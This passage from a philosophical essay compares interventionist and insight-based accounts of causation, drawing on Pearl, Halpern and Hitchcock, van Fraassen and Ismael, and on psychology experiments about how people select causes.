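Almost all of these standards already assume a notion of cause. Woodward's requirement ranks claims about what would happen under interventions, and stability is a property of causal links. Halpern and Pearl argue that their definition of explanation is not circular, because it uses causal models, which do not depend on any notion of explanation. Someone who defines a cause as whatever explains best cannot use this defence, because their causal models would then depend on a notion of explanation.

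If we removed causation from the communication-first account to break the circle, any helpful statement could count as an explanation. Suppose Bob asks why there was a storm while deciding whether to buy a barometer. It would help him to learn that the needle of a neighbour's barometer fell beforehand, so the falling needle might be the best explanation of the storm, and therefore its cause. The requirement that an answer cite an actual cause prevents this.

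Strevens avoids circularity by using two causal notions. He takes a basic relation of causal influence from physics and uses it to say what explains an event. He then uses explanation to define the everyday claim that one thing caused another. His definition of one kind of causation still depends on another kind.

Unification is the only one of the standards that does not mention causes, and Kitcher hoped to derive causal claims from it. It handles the barometer well, since low pressure accounts for both the needle and the storm. It has more trouble with the direction of causation. Eric Barnes objected that in Newtonian physics we can use the same equations to calculate the planets' past positions from their future positions as easily as the reverse. The two patterns of reasoning seem to unify equally well, but the future positions do not cause the past ones. We could add that causes must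 come before their effects, but then we would no longer be deriving causal claims from unification alone.

An insight-based theorist could stop trying to define causation, much as Woodward does not try to define it in non-causal terms. The theorist would instead use insight to select among the causes identified by an account like Pearl's or Lewis's. The pigeon's peck would have many causes, including the light in the room and the trainer's work, and the theorist could still say why the redness of the target is the one to mention. But the theorist could then disagree with Pearl only about whether something deserves to be called *the* cause, not about whether it was a cause at all.

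## Which of many causes do people pick out?

A forest fire needs oxygen, fuel and something to ignite it, so each is a but-for cause. Yet if someone finds a burnt match at the scene, most people say the match caused the fire and don't mention the oxygen. Psychologists call this causal selection. Lewis deliberately left it out of his theory, while the insight-based account depends on it. An interventionist can try to explain it by adding probabilities or a ranking of possibilities to a structural causal model.

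### Necessary and sufficient causes

The but-for test checks whether the cause was necessary for the effect. We can also ask whether the cause was sufficient, meaning that adding it to a situation where neither the cause nor the effect was present would have produced the effect. Pearl expresses the answer to each question as a probability. Below, 1 means that something happens, 0 means that it does not, and Y(X = 1) is the value Y would have if X were set to 1.

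```
probability of necessity   = P( Y(X = 0) = 0, given X = 1 and Y = 1 )
probability of sufficiency = P( Y(X = 1) = 1, given X = 0 and Y = 0 )
```

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, applies this to the match and the oxygen. He takes the fuel for granted, so there is a fire exactly when a match is struck and oxygen is present. He assumes only that oxygen is common and struck matches are rare. Suppose their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and neither affects the other.

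The probability of necessity is 1 for both the match and the oxygen, since removing either would have prevented the fire. The probability of sufficiency for the match is the probability that striking one would start a fire in a place where nobody has struck one. This is 0.99, the probability that oxygen is present. For the oxygen, it is the probability that adding some would start a fire in a place that has none. This is only 0.01, because someone would have to be striking a match. The match is therefore far more likely to be sufficient. If we swap the two numbers, as for a factory where sparks fly constantly and the owners keep oxygen out, the oxygen is more likely to be sufficient.

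The probability of sufficiency differs from the chance that an intervention would succeed. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a room has both a struck match and oxygen, or neither. If we force a match to be struck in every room, half of them catch fire. But any room without a struck match also lacks oxygen, so striking a match there would not have started a fire, and the probability of sufficiency is 0. An experiment can measure the chance that an intervention would succeed, but finding the probability of sufficiency requires the equations and Pearl's three-step calculation.

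Pearl also considers two separate coins, one for the match and one for the oxygen, and calculates a probability of sufficiency of 1/3. This seems to be a slip, because he conditions only on there being no fire. His definition also conditions on nobody having struck a match, which makes the chance of oxygen 1/2.

### Ranking possibilities by how normal they are

A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers count the weather as a cause but not the neighbour's failure, and others count both. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that no theory based only on counterfactual dependence can treat the weather and the neighbour's failure differently, and that no single verdict can match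 everyone's opinion.

One proposal is to add a ranking of possible situations from more to less normal. People who agree on all the equations in a causal model can still disagree about the cause if they rank the situations differently. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already appealed to a finding that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine.

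*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) states the method briefly. For each candidate cause, we look for a witness, an imagined situation that shows that the effect depends on that cause. We discard any witness that is less normal than what actually happened, and rank the causes by how normal their best remaining witnesses are. The witness for the match is a forest with oxygen and no struck match, which describes most forests on most days. The witness for the oxygen is someone striking a match in a forest without oxygen, which we discard because it is much less normal than a forest fire.

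Taken strictly, this rule means the oxygen was not a cause of the fire, which contradicts both Lewis and the but-for test. An interventionist could avoid this by ranking the witnesses without discarding any. The oxygen would then be a cause, but a worse one than the match.

Halpern and Hitchcock allow "normal" to mean either usual or in keeping with a rule, and they leave open which considerations should count. Their framework can therefore represent many opinions, but it predicts what someone will say only if we already know how that person ranks the possibilities by normality.

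### Imagining how else things could have gone

UC Santa Barbara's *The Psychology of Causality* describes a case that is harder to explain by ranking causes. Carl's request for research money goes to Alice, who approves nearly everything, and Bill, who rejects most requests. Both approve it. If Carl needed both approvals, most people say he got the money because of Bill. If either approval was enough, they say it was because of Alice.

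The psychologist Tadeg Quillien explains this with the counterfactual effect size model. In this model, people imagine many ways things could have gone, and judge a factor by how strongly it correlates with the effect across those possibilities. Suppose Alice approves 90% of requests and Bill 10%, independently of each other. The table compares the scores. It includes another of Pearl's quantities, the probability of necessity *and* sufficiency, which is the probability that the effect would happen with the cause and not without it.

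| Measure | Both approvals needed | Either approval enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | Alice 1, Bill 1 | Alice 0.9, Bill 0.1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | Alice 0.1, Bill 0.9 | Alice 1, Bill 1 |
| Normality of the witness | Bill's is more normal | same witness for both |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | Alice 0.1, Bill 0.9 | Alice 0.9, Bill 0.1 |
| Correlation with getting the money | Alice 0.10, Bill 0.94 | Alice 0.94, Bill 0.10 |
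| Whom most people name | Bill | Alice |

Sufficiency alone explains the first column and necessity alone explains the second. The necessity scores in the second column are based only on the facts that the person in question approved and that Carl got the money. For someone who knows that both people approved, the scores are 0. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking explains the first column but not the second. When either approval is enough, the money depends on one person's approval only if the other person refuses. The witness for each cause is therefore the situation where both refuse, so neither cause can rank higher.

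The last two measures explain both columns. They differ because a correlation also depends on how much the factor varies, so a factor that is almost always present gets a low score.

Because a correlation can also mislead, as with the barometer and the storm, the full model uses interventions. In each imagined situation, we reset the factor, hold fixed everything that does not depend on it, and record how much the effect changes. We then average these changes and multiply by the ratio of the factor's standard deviation to the effect's. The barometer scores zero because resetting it does not change the storm. When nothing influences both the factor and the effect, the result equals the ordinary correlation.

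*Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, by Quillien and Lucas, adds a rule about which alternatives people imagine. For each factor whose value comes from outside the model, people keep the actual value with probability s, and otherwise draw a new one according to how likely each value usually is. If s is 0.5, an event that happened but usually has a 10% chance will occur in 55% of the imagined cases.

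### Games with urns

Quillien and Lucas tested their model with a game of chance. Three urns hold 20 balls each, of which 1, 10 and 19 are coloured. A player draws one ball from each urn and wins if at least two of the drawn balls are coloured. Participants played ten rounds, then watched another player win and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the player won because of each coloured ball. The table gives the average ratings from participants who passed all the comprehension checks.

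| Round | Urn with 1 coloured ball | Urn with 10 | Urn with 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three balls coloured (191 people) | 5.52 | 6.52 | 5.12 |
| Black ball from the last urn (197 people) | 7.65 | 6.36 | not asked about |

In the first round no single draw was a but-for cause, because any two coloured balls were enough. People still rated the middle urn highest. The first urn usually gives a black ball and the last a coloured one, so the game usually depends on the middle urn. In the second round both coloured balls were necessary, but people rated the rare one higher. The urns and rules were the same in both rounds, so people's answers must also have depended on what happened in the round they watched, and not only on which urn usually matters most.

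The main rival was the necessity-sufficiency model of Thomas Icard and colleagues. It averages whether the event was necessary in the actual case and how often it is sufficient in general, giving more weight to sufficiency when the event is likely. For the first round, it wrongly predicted that people would favour the urn with 19 coloured balls. It also failed in a smaller experiment with 37 people and four urns, where any three coloured balls won. All four balls drawn were coloured, and people rated the unlikely ones higher (6.45 against 5.35), but the model predicted the opposite.

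The necessity-sufficiency model did better than Quillien and Lucas's model in a third experiment, with 545 people. The player needed one orange ball and at least one purple ball, and there were two purple urns. The necessity-sufficiency model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.98, compared with 0.80 for Quillien and Lucas's model. Each correlation is based on only five averages, so the two figures are weak evidence of how much the models differ in accuracy. Quillien and Lucas's model fit better in the other experiments.

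### Billiard balls and pinball

People are told the probabilities in the urn games, but in other situations they have to work out what would have happened. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reviews experiments in which people watched animated billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, and B goes through a gate. One group rated whether A caused B to go through, and another rated whether B would have missed if A had not been there. Across 18 animations, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96.

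This could have been because the collisions looked different, so the researchers made pairs of animations with identical collisions but different surroundings. In one pair, an obstacle would have stopped B even without A in the first animation, but B would have gone through the gate without A in the second. People said that A prevented B from going through the gate in the second animation but not in the first. A theory based only on the forces between the balls can't explain this.

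The researchers also tracked people's eyes before the collision. Among people asked to judge causes, about a quarter of rapid eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A. The share was similar among people asked to judge what would have happened without A, but it was 8% among people who only had to report where the ball went.

Quillien and Lucas found something similar with a pinball game. A top flipper sends the ball to one of two lower flippers, and the player wins if that flipper then sends it into a bucket. The 357 participants rated the top flipper 7.11 on average if the lower flipper that the ball never reached pointed away from a bucket, and 4.95 if it pointed towards one.

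But people care about more than whether the outcome depends on the cause. In one of Gerstenberg's animations, ball B knocks away ball A, which would have stopped ball E from going through the gate. E would have missed without B, yet people gave B little responsibility. In another, A hits a stationary ball B, which knocks E through. People rated B's responsibility fairly high, even though E would have gone through without it. Gerstenberg therefore distinguishes whether-causes, which determine whether the outcome happens, from how-causes, for which a small change to the cause would slightly change how the outcome happens. On this account, "enabled" applies to a whether-cause, and "caused" applies to something that is both a whether-cause and a how-cause.

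### Which states won the election?

Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, tested the effect size model on an event with many more causes. About a month after Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, they asked 207 Americans who had followed the election closely to rate, for each of the 26 states he won, to what extent he won the presidency because he won that state. They calculated the model's scores from two news organisations' forecasts, which contained 40,000 and 80,000 simulated elections.

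The effect size model's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.77 for both forecasts. The necessity-sufficiency model's scores correlated at about 0.6 for the states where they could be calculated, and those of a model that used only how close each state came to being decisive correlated at 0.36. Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency also fit the ratings less well than the effect size model.

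People gave Arizona and Georgia higher ratings than California, even though California has the most votes in the electoral college, which chooses the president, and was the only state whose loss alone would have cost Biden the presidency. Biden was almost certain to win California, so his result there varied little across the simulations and correlated only weakly with the overall result. Biden and Trump voters ranked the states in nearly the same order, although Trump voters gave lower ratings overall.

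This study could not rule out the possibility that participants were repeating what commentators had said about Georgia and Arizona, which were in the news for days after the vote. This explanation is less likely for the urn games, which had no commentators.

### Four models and five mice

In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues fitted four models to each person's answers instead of only to group averages. They taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. Each student then made 56 judgements. Some were ordinary predictions, some were about what would have happened in a particular mouse, and some were about how far D was present or absent because of another hormone.

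The four models all score causes with the effect size rule, but each has a different rule for which alternatives people imagine. The first uses Quillien and Lucas's rule, which keeps what happened with probability s. The second starts from the actual values of the outside factors and changes them in a limited number of random steps. The third does the same with the hormones themselves, and the fourth ignores what actually happened.

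| Model | Average correlation with a student's answers | Students it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps actual values with probability s | 0.68 | 40% |
| Random steps from the outside factors | 0.68 | 29% |
| Random steps from the hormones | 0.61 | 10% |
| Ignores what happened | 0.57 | 21% |

The first two models fit equally well, and the second also describes a process people could carry out in their heads. Both models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average ratings of causes, but 0.73 with individual students' ratings. Both also gave A too little credit when all four hormones were present, so they seem to undervalue a cause that works through an intermediate step. Since every model used the same scoring rule, the study could not show whether that rule is better than Pearl's probabilities or a ranking by normality.

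### What people mean by "cause"

People gave different answers about the billiard balls and the flippers when the visible events were the same but what would have happened otherwise was different, so their judgements do depend on counterfactuals. They also depend on how likely each factor was. For many of the but-for causes in these experiments, that likelihood was the main difference between a high rating and a low one.

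This second influence looks like a concern with explanation. Quillien and Barlev note that someone who hears that Biden won because he won Pennsylvania learns that Pennsylvania might be decisive again. This fits the communication-first account of explanation. The wording of the questions may also have encouraged this concern. Participants in the urn, pinball, election and mouse studies were all asked whether something happened *because* of a factor, and only those in the billiard-ball experiments were asked whether one thing *caused* another. A follower of Davidson could say that the first group of studies measured which explanations people like, without asking whether the less popular factors were causes at all.

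The results don't favour the insight-based account over Pearl's either. Quillien and Lucas treat causal selection as a step after people have separated causes from everything else. On their view, oxygen and lightning are both causes of a forest fire, and the colour of the trees is not. Their model then explains why people pick the lightning over the oxygen. It calculates its scores from the effects of interventions in a structural causal model, so it already relies on something like Pearl's theory.

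The models don't yet cover every ordinary use of "cause". Quillien and Lucas leave preemption to the earlier step, and Gerstenberg's model only partly explains it. In one example of preemption, A knocks a ball through the gate just before B would have, and people give A the highest possible rating even though the ball would have gone through anyway. The models also don't explain why people consider some factors and not others, such as the gardener but not the Queen.

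### Why usage does not settle the matter

Even a model that predicted every answer would not explain what causation is. Bernstein argues in *Intuitions and The Metaphysics of Causation* that the relevance of people's judgements depends on what a theory of causation is for. A theory that contradicts those judgements is a bad analysis of the concept people use, but the contradiction is no objection if the theory aims to describe a relation that would exist even if nobody thought about it. Bernstein adds that many theories mix the two aims without making this explicit.

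A theory of causation can't entirely ignore how people use the word "cause." Bernstein imagines a theory on which one event causes another whenever both happen on a Thursday, and that theory would no longer be about causation. But usage may not give a clear answer. Suppose two scientists each give a victim an electric shock. In one version either shock would have been enough to kill him, and in the other it took both. Each scientist is more of a cause in the first version if causing means transferring energy, but in the second if it means that the death depended on what the scientist did. Researchers rarely check in surveys which of these ideas people have in mind, and the way a story is told may suggest one or the other.

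People can also use the word "cause" differently for good reasons. Pearl points out that in chemistry fire is oxidation, so oxygen is the active agent and the match only supplies some heat. Quillien warns that anyone who trusts the everyday judgement that oxygen doesn't matter will not understand how fire works. A chemist and a fire investigator can name different causes of the same fire while agreeing that it needed both the match and the oxygen.

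## Does the cause depend on who is asking?

When a man dies in a road accident, a physician might say the cause was multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson used this example to argue that an event has as many causes as it has explanations. Van Fraassen, who quotes Hanson, adds that a factor stands out to someone as "the cause" because of that person's interests and way of approaching the problem.

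The example suggests an argument against the insight-based account:

1. Which explanation of an event is most insightful depends on what someone knows and wants.
2. What caused the event does not depend on what anyone knows or wants.
3. So the cause of an event is not whatever explains it best.

The conclusion follows, because if two things are the same, one cannot vary while the other stays fixed. A defender of the insight-based account therefore has to reject one of the premises. The second is hard to reject, because investigators who examine the wreck a week later assume that whatever caused the crash had already done so, and that sending a different investigator would not change the cause. But "depends" could mean several things, and on every account of causation, the cause depends on who is asking in at least one of those senses.

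### Four kinds of dependence

What counts as the cause can depend on the foil, the alternative we compare the event with. If there are shrubs only at this bend, they explain why the car crashed here rather than at the bend before, while the brakes explain why it crashed rather than stopping in time.

The cause can depend on what the asker already knows. Suppose the dead man's sister and a neighbour both ask why he crashed rather than stopping in time. The sister knows that the brakes were bad but has never seen the road, so she learns more from hearing about the shrubs. The neighbour walks past the shrubs every day and learns more from hearing about the brakes.

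Values and norms also affect which cause people name. The barrister names the driver because drivers have a duty to look where they are going. If the law also required the town to trim its shrubs, the barrister might name the town instead.

Finally, what counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. The physician's model of the death has variables for organs and blood vessels but not for the brakes, so the brakes cannot be a cause in that model.

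| Account | Foil | Asker's knowledge | Values and norms | Choice of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl and Woodward | no | no | only through the variables | yes |
| Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ranking | no | no | yes | yes |
| Schaffer's four-place view | yes | no | no | no |
| Montminy and Russo | no | no | yes | no |
| Insight-based | yes | usually | usually | yes |

Under Pearl's definition, what caused an event does not depend on what the asker knows, although his three-step calculation for single cases starts from that knowledge. Someone who knows little about the crash will be less sure whether better brakes would have prevented it, but their ignorance does not change whether the brakes would have done so.

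Norms can still affect what counts as a cause through the choice of variables. Woodward uses the idea of a "serious possibility" to decide which variables belong in a model. Montminy and Russo think this amounts to asking which alternatives to a cause are relevant, and they decide this partly by appeal to norms. They also require a cause to make a significant difference. When Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, the gravity of a distant planet very slightly alters the rock's path, and therefore how the bottle shatters. They deny that the planet caused the bottle to shatter, because the difference is not significant. An interventionist can do without a rule about significance only because the choice of variables determines which differences count. Removing the planet makes no difference if the effect variable records whether the bottle shatters, but if it records exactly where each splinter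 lands, removing the planet changes its value, and the planet is a cause.

The last row of the table says "usually" because some standards of insight don't depend on the listener. Strevens removes details from a description until only those that made a difference remain, and the result is the same for every listener, so he would reject the first premise. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) would also reject it, since it disputes the view that the truth of an explanation depends on what the context makes relevant. The argument applies to versions of the insight-based account that measure insight by what a particular person would learn.

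### Can any fact explain any other?

A defender of such a version could accept that insight depends on the asker and hope that this dependence has reasonable limits. Van Fraassen's theory, in which a why-question consists of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation, is a good test of that hope. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that the theory sets no such limits. Lloyd and Anderson's *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) describes this argument and defends van Fraassen against it.

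If the relevance relation can be chosen freely, van Fraassen's conditions let any true statement answer a why-question about any other. Suppose a car crashed instead of stopping in time, and it rained in Lisbon last Tuesday. The topic is the crash, and the contrast class contains the crash and the car's stopping in time. The relevance relation can be defined to hold between the rain in Lisbon and this topic and contrast class, and between nothing else. The answer "the car crashed, rather than stopping in time, because it rained in Lisbon last Tuesday" then meets all the conditions, since everything it states is true and the rain bears the chosen relation to the question. It is also the only answer, because nothing else bears that relation.

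If the cause is whatever explains best, the rain in Lisbon caused the crash for anyone who asks this question. The insight-based account would then rule out nothing as a cause.

Kitcher and Salmon also gave an example of a question someone might really ask: why did John F. Kennedy die on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year? If the questioner wants an answer in terms of astral influence, a true description of the positions of the stars and planets would count as one. They thought we should reject the question, because modern science does not recognise astral influence.

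Alan Richardson replied that they had misread van Fraassen, and Lloyd and Anderson agree. For van Fraassen, accepted science determines which factors could be relevant, and the asker's interests only choose among those. He would therefore reject the Kennedy question too, so it makes no difference how he would grade an astrological answer. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise argues that the charge misunderstands the role of context in the theory.

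Van Fraassen holds that a theory's aim is to agree with what we can observe. Kitcher and Salmon argued that objective limits on relevance would commit him to another objective merit that theories can have, beyond this agreement. Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can find out which relations are objective only by consulting our best theories, as Kitcher and Salmon themselves did when they rejected astral influence.

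This is a good defence of a theory of explanation, which is what van Fraassen was offering, but it is less help in defining causes. Lloyd and Anderson accept that a person with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the question about Kennedy. Many educated people in the fifteenth century had no such grounds. If accepted science sets the limits on what can be a cause, the planets caused deaths in the fifteenth century and stopped causing them when astronomers gave up astrology. Insight-based theorists can avoid this by saying that the limits come from how the world works, whether or not anyone knows it. But they then need a way other than insight to say which factors affect an outcome.

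### The tower and the shadow

An old puzzle about explanation shows how interventions can do this. If we know the position of the sun, we can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the length of the shadow. Yet the height seems to explain the shadow, but not the other way around. Van Fraassen thinks this difference comes from what people usually want to know, so a change of context should sometimes reverse it. He wrote a short story to illustrate such a reversal.

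In van Fraassen's story, the narrator has tea on the terrace of the Chevalier de St. X and complains about the long shadow of a tower. The Chevalier says he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where one of his ancestors greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 then, so he made it 175 feet high, and the height determines the length of the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the narrator that the tower really marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. She says he vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high.

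In the housemaid's version, the shadow seems to explain the height. We can see what has changed by writing down a structural model. Suppose the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, so that a shadow is about 1.73 times as long as the tower is high. The Chevalier's version is then:

```
height = 175 feet
shadow = 1.73 × height
```

A 175-foot tower casts a shadow about 303 feet long. If builders take 75 feet off the top of the tower, the shadow shrinks to 173 feet. If someone instead shortens the shadow to 173 feet by pointing floodlights at its far end, the tower is still 175 feet high. The tower's height therefore causes the shadow's length, not the other way around.

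The housemaid's version has a different first equation:

```
height = length of shadow that the Chevalier wants ÷ 1.73
shadow = 1.73 × height
```

The floodlights still don't change the tower's height. Changing the Chevalier's mind before he built the tower would have changed its height, so his wish for a long shadow caused the height, not the shadow itself. Van Fraassen himself says that the relevant factor in the story becomes a person's desires. The housemaid's explanation even relies on the usual direction of causation, because the Chevalier could get the shadow he wanted by choosing a height only if the height affects the shadow.

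According to Lloyd and Anderson, Kitcher and Salmon seem to accept that the story describes a context in which an odd explanation is acceptable, but they deny that this solves the puzzle. Kitcher and Salmon are right about causation, because the floodlights have the same effect in both versions of the story even though the listener learns something different in each.

A long shadow is still good evidence of a tall tower, and confusing evidence with causes leads to strange results. In the *Epilogue* to *Causality*, Pearl describes a computer program with two rules. The first is that if the grass is wet, it rained, and the second is that if you break a particular bottle, the grass gets wet. The program combines them and concludes that if you break the bottle, it rained.

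### What does an intervention hold fixed?

Van Fraassen also argues against counterfactuals in general, and the floodlight test relies on one. Someone who knows that a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder says that if Tom lit it, there would be an explosion. Someone else knows that Tom is very cautious and always disconnects a fuse before lighting it, and says that if Tom lit it, there would be no explosion. The two speakers do not contradict each other, because they hold different facts fixed. Van Fraassen concludes that the truth of a counterfactual depends on what the speaker has in mind. Since scientific statements do not depend on the speaker in this way, he thinks science implies no counterfactuals, apart from some limiting cases.

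A structural model separates the two claims:

```
disconnected = Tom decides to light the fuse
lit          = Tom decides to light the fuse
explosion    = lit and not disconnected
```

Suppose Tom has decided not to light the fuse. If we force the fuse to be lit, such as by dropping a match on it, it is still connected and the gunpowder explodes. If we change Tom's decision, he disconnects the fuse first and nothing explodes. Both speakers were right, but about different interventions, because "if Tom lit the fuse" could mean either one. Once we specify the intervention, the answer no longer depends on what anyone has in mind.

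The same reply works for the road accident. Van Fraassen points out that the planner holds the brakes fixed and varies the shrubs, while the mechanic does the reverse, and nobody can do both at once. But both comparisons can be true. The car would not have crashed with better brakes, and it would not have crashed with lower shrubs, so the brakes and the shrubs are both causes on the interventionist account.

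An intervention has a definite meaning only within a model, and someone has to choose the model's variables. Ismael, in *Causal Content and Global Laws*, notes that whether one thing causes another is not well defined until we choose the variables, and that adding variables makes some causal arrows appear and others vanish. In a model with only a switch and a lamp, for example, the switch is a direct cause of the light. If we add a variable for the current in the wire, the switch affects the lamp only through the current, so it is no longer a direct cause. This does little harm, because flipping the switch changes the light in both models.

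Choosing different variables can also change whether something is a cause at all. Suppose that hot water flows into a bath at 4 litres a minute and cold water at 6 litres a minute, so that after ten minutes the bath contains 100 litres. We can model this with the hot flow and the cold flow, or with the hot flow and the total flow:

```
Model 1:  volume = 10 × (hot + cold)
Model 2:  volume = 10 × total
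```

Both equations are true of every bath filled for ten minutes. In the first model, raising the hot flow to 5 leaves the cold flow at 6, so the bath ends up with 110 litres and the hot flow is a cause of the volume. In the second model, the same change leaves the total flow at 10, so the bath still ends up with 100 litres and the hot flow is not a cause of the volume.

The answers differ because "raising the hot flow" is a different action in each model. In the second, the cold flow has to fall from 6 to 5 at the same time. Which model is right depends on the plumbing. If there are two separate taps, turning the hot one leaves the cold flow unchanged, so the first model is right. If there is a mixer tap with one control for total flow and another for temperature, the second is right. Pearl requires each equation to represent a mechanism that could change without altering the others, so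 the plumbing determines which of the two models is acceptable, although the modeller can still choose which question to ask.

This reply does not cover every case. In the forest fire example, adding a variable for "the match starts the fire without any lightning" made the lightning an actual cause on its own, although the fire and its mechanism stayed the same. Verdicts about which event actually caused an outcome therefore depend more on the modeller's choices than verdicts about what an intervention would change. Montminy and Russo class Halpern and Pearl's definition as contextualist because its verdicts are relative to a model. Contextualism is the view that the truth of a causal sentence varies with its context.

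### A model of the whole universe

A modeller also has to decide what to leave outside the model. Pearl illustrates this in the *Epilogue* with a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye. If we model only what is outside the body, a movement of the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle. If we model the brain, the ray of light causes the hand to move. Pearl concludes that the direction of causation depends on which part of the universe we model. But the two descriptions are compatible if we keep track of time, since the hand can affect the light at one moment and the light can affect the hand a moment later.

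Pearl's claim that causation disappears from a model of the entire universe is harder to answer. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1913 that physics has no use for causes. Pearl accepts that the equations of physics have no direction, but says that "A causes B" and "B causes A" differ in which equation we remove when we intervene. If the model includes everything, nobody is outside it to remove either equation. Causation would then exist only for someone looking at part of the world, which is uncomfortably close to the objection that the insight-based account makes causes depend on who is asking.

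Ismael concludes instead that a model of the whole leaves out facts that models of the parts contain. In a clock, for example, the minute hand always turns twelve times as fast as the hour hand, and a bell strikes every hour. The wheel that turns the minute hand might trip the bell, or the wheel that turns the hour hand might, or a third wheel might drive both hands and trip the bell. The same law would describe the running clock perfectly in all three cases, because the wheels never move independently while the clock is running. To find out which case is right, a clockmaker has to take the clock apart and turn one wheel while holding another still.

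Ismael argues that if the laws keep any two quantities, A and B, in a constant ratio, those laws cannot determine whether A causes some later event, B causes it, or an earlier event causes all three. The answer depends on what would happen if A and B varied separately, which the laws never allow.

The laws of physics do allow clocks with their wheels arranged differently, so one could object that nothing is missing if we consider every arrangement they permit. Ismael accepts that this may work if the theory puts no limits on how parts can combine. But physicists work out which arrangements are possible from what they know about the parts, so the facts about parts come first. Ismael therefore regards causal relations as real features of the mechanisms that make up the world.

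People need to know causal facts because they act on parts of the world. A driver who only wants to predict a breakdown doesn't need to know whether dirty oil causes breakdowns or is merely a sign of one coming, but a mechanic deciding whether to change the oil does.

### The point of view of agents

Other philosophers accept that causation depends on agents' point of view. Huw Price argues that on an interventionist account the distinction between cause and effect is perspectival, and Woodward has disputed this. Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, responds to their exchange by separating different ways a concept can depend on its users.

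Even if Price is right, the cause need not depend on who is asking. The barrister and the carriage-builder disagree about the cause of death, but both are agents who remember the past and try to influence the future. The Czech article *Perspektivistická genealogie kauzality* presents the direction of causation as the product of a perspective we all share. It disputes the theory's claim that we get the idea of causation from our success as agents, and argues that creatures who only observed the world could also have a use for distinguishing causes from effects.

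The philosopher Jason DeWitt argues that Price's case rests on an unacceptable premise. In DeWitt's view, people identify causes through their own concerns and practices, but the causal relation itself does not depend on any agent's perspective. DeWitt considers Ismael's position consistent with this view.

### Relative claims can still be true

Van Fraassen compares explanation with being older or being a neighbour. A person is older only in relation to someone else, but if Anna was born before Ben, she is older than Ben whoever asks. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory of explanation is thoroughly pragmatic only if we cannot remove its dependence on context by stating the context explicitly.

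All four kinds of dependence can pass this test. We can state the foil, write out the model, say which possibilities count as normal, and even state what the asker knows. "For the sister, who knows about the brakes but not the road, the shrubs best explain the crash" is true or false for everyone. So an insight-based theorist can reject the second premise of the objection without making causal claims a matter of opinion.

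A relation of this kind does not behave like causation. On Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation, a fact that someone already knows explains nothing to that person. If causes were explanations in this sense, the faulty brakes would stop being the cause of the crash for the investigators as soon as they found the fault. The communication-first account of explanation avoids this result, but it makes the best answer depend on what the listener plans to do.

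The theorist could instead judge insight against a fixed body of knowledge. Van Fraassen saw the need for something similar in grading answers. Anyone who asks why the car crashed already knows that it did, and so gives the crash a probability of 1, which no answer can raise. He therefore judges answers against only part of what the asker knows, namely general theories and some facts that do not imply the crash. But he says that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to choose that part, and he leaves the choice to context.

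Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, accepts that there are objective facts about causation but denies that they all concern a single causal relation. Philosophers often write as if there were one such relation, which we could analyse and then test for in doubtful cases. Pearl defines several causal concepts, including total effects, direct effects and actual causes, and does not reserve the word "causation" for any of them. Different people may care about different relations, but whether each relation holds does not depend on who cares about it. "The factor that best explains this outcome to this listener" could be added to these concepts, but it would have no special claim to be *the* definition of a cause.

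A more common view, which Hitchcock attributes to most philosophers, is that causes are objective and only the selection among them is relative. Even van Fraassen says that every theory of causation must allow for such selection. If David's alarm clock wakes him at seven, we say that he woke because it rang. We do not say that he woke because he went to sleep the night before, although he would not have woken if he hadn't.

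This view keeps both premises of the objection, because insight can vary with the asker while the causes stay the same. An insight-based theorist who wants a rival definition of causation must also say that a factor is a cause only in relation to some question. Van Fraassen imagines an omniscient being with no interests, which has the information to answer any why-question but never asks one, so it has no explanations. The theorist could reply that a crash has causes in relation to questions that someone *could* ask, even if nobody does. But the being already knows that the car would have stopped if the brakes had been sound, and for an interventionist that fact is enough to make the faulty brakes a cause.

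## What causes the output of a deterministic program?

Both accounts define causes by comparison with something that did not happen, either another value of a variable or a foil. But a deterministic program given the input 91 can run in only one way, so it isn't obvious what could make a claim about a different run true.

The input is the easy case, because the program accepts other numbers. The steps in between are harder. When the unaltered program runs on 91, the test at 7 always succeeds, so saying what the output would have been if that test had failed seems to describe something impossible.

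On Pearl's view, the claim about the test at 7 describes how the rest of the program would respond if someone set that test's result from outside. The equation for the output covers this case because it gives the printed word for every combination of test results, including combinations that no input produces. It applies whether the results come from earlier steps or someone sets them directly. A programmer can check the claim by pausing the program, overwriting one value in memory and letting it continue.

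Determinism makes this check better than most experiments. A programmer can restore exactly the same starting state, change one thing and run the program again, which a doctor can't do with a patient. If the output changes, the alteration must have caused the difference, because the unaltered program would have produced the same output again. If the program used randomness, a single changed output could be due to chance.

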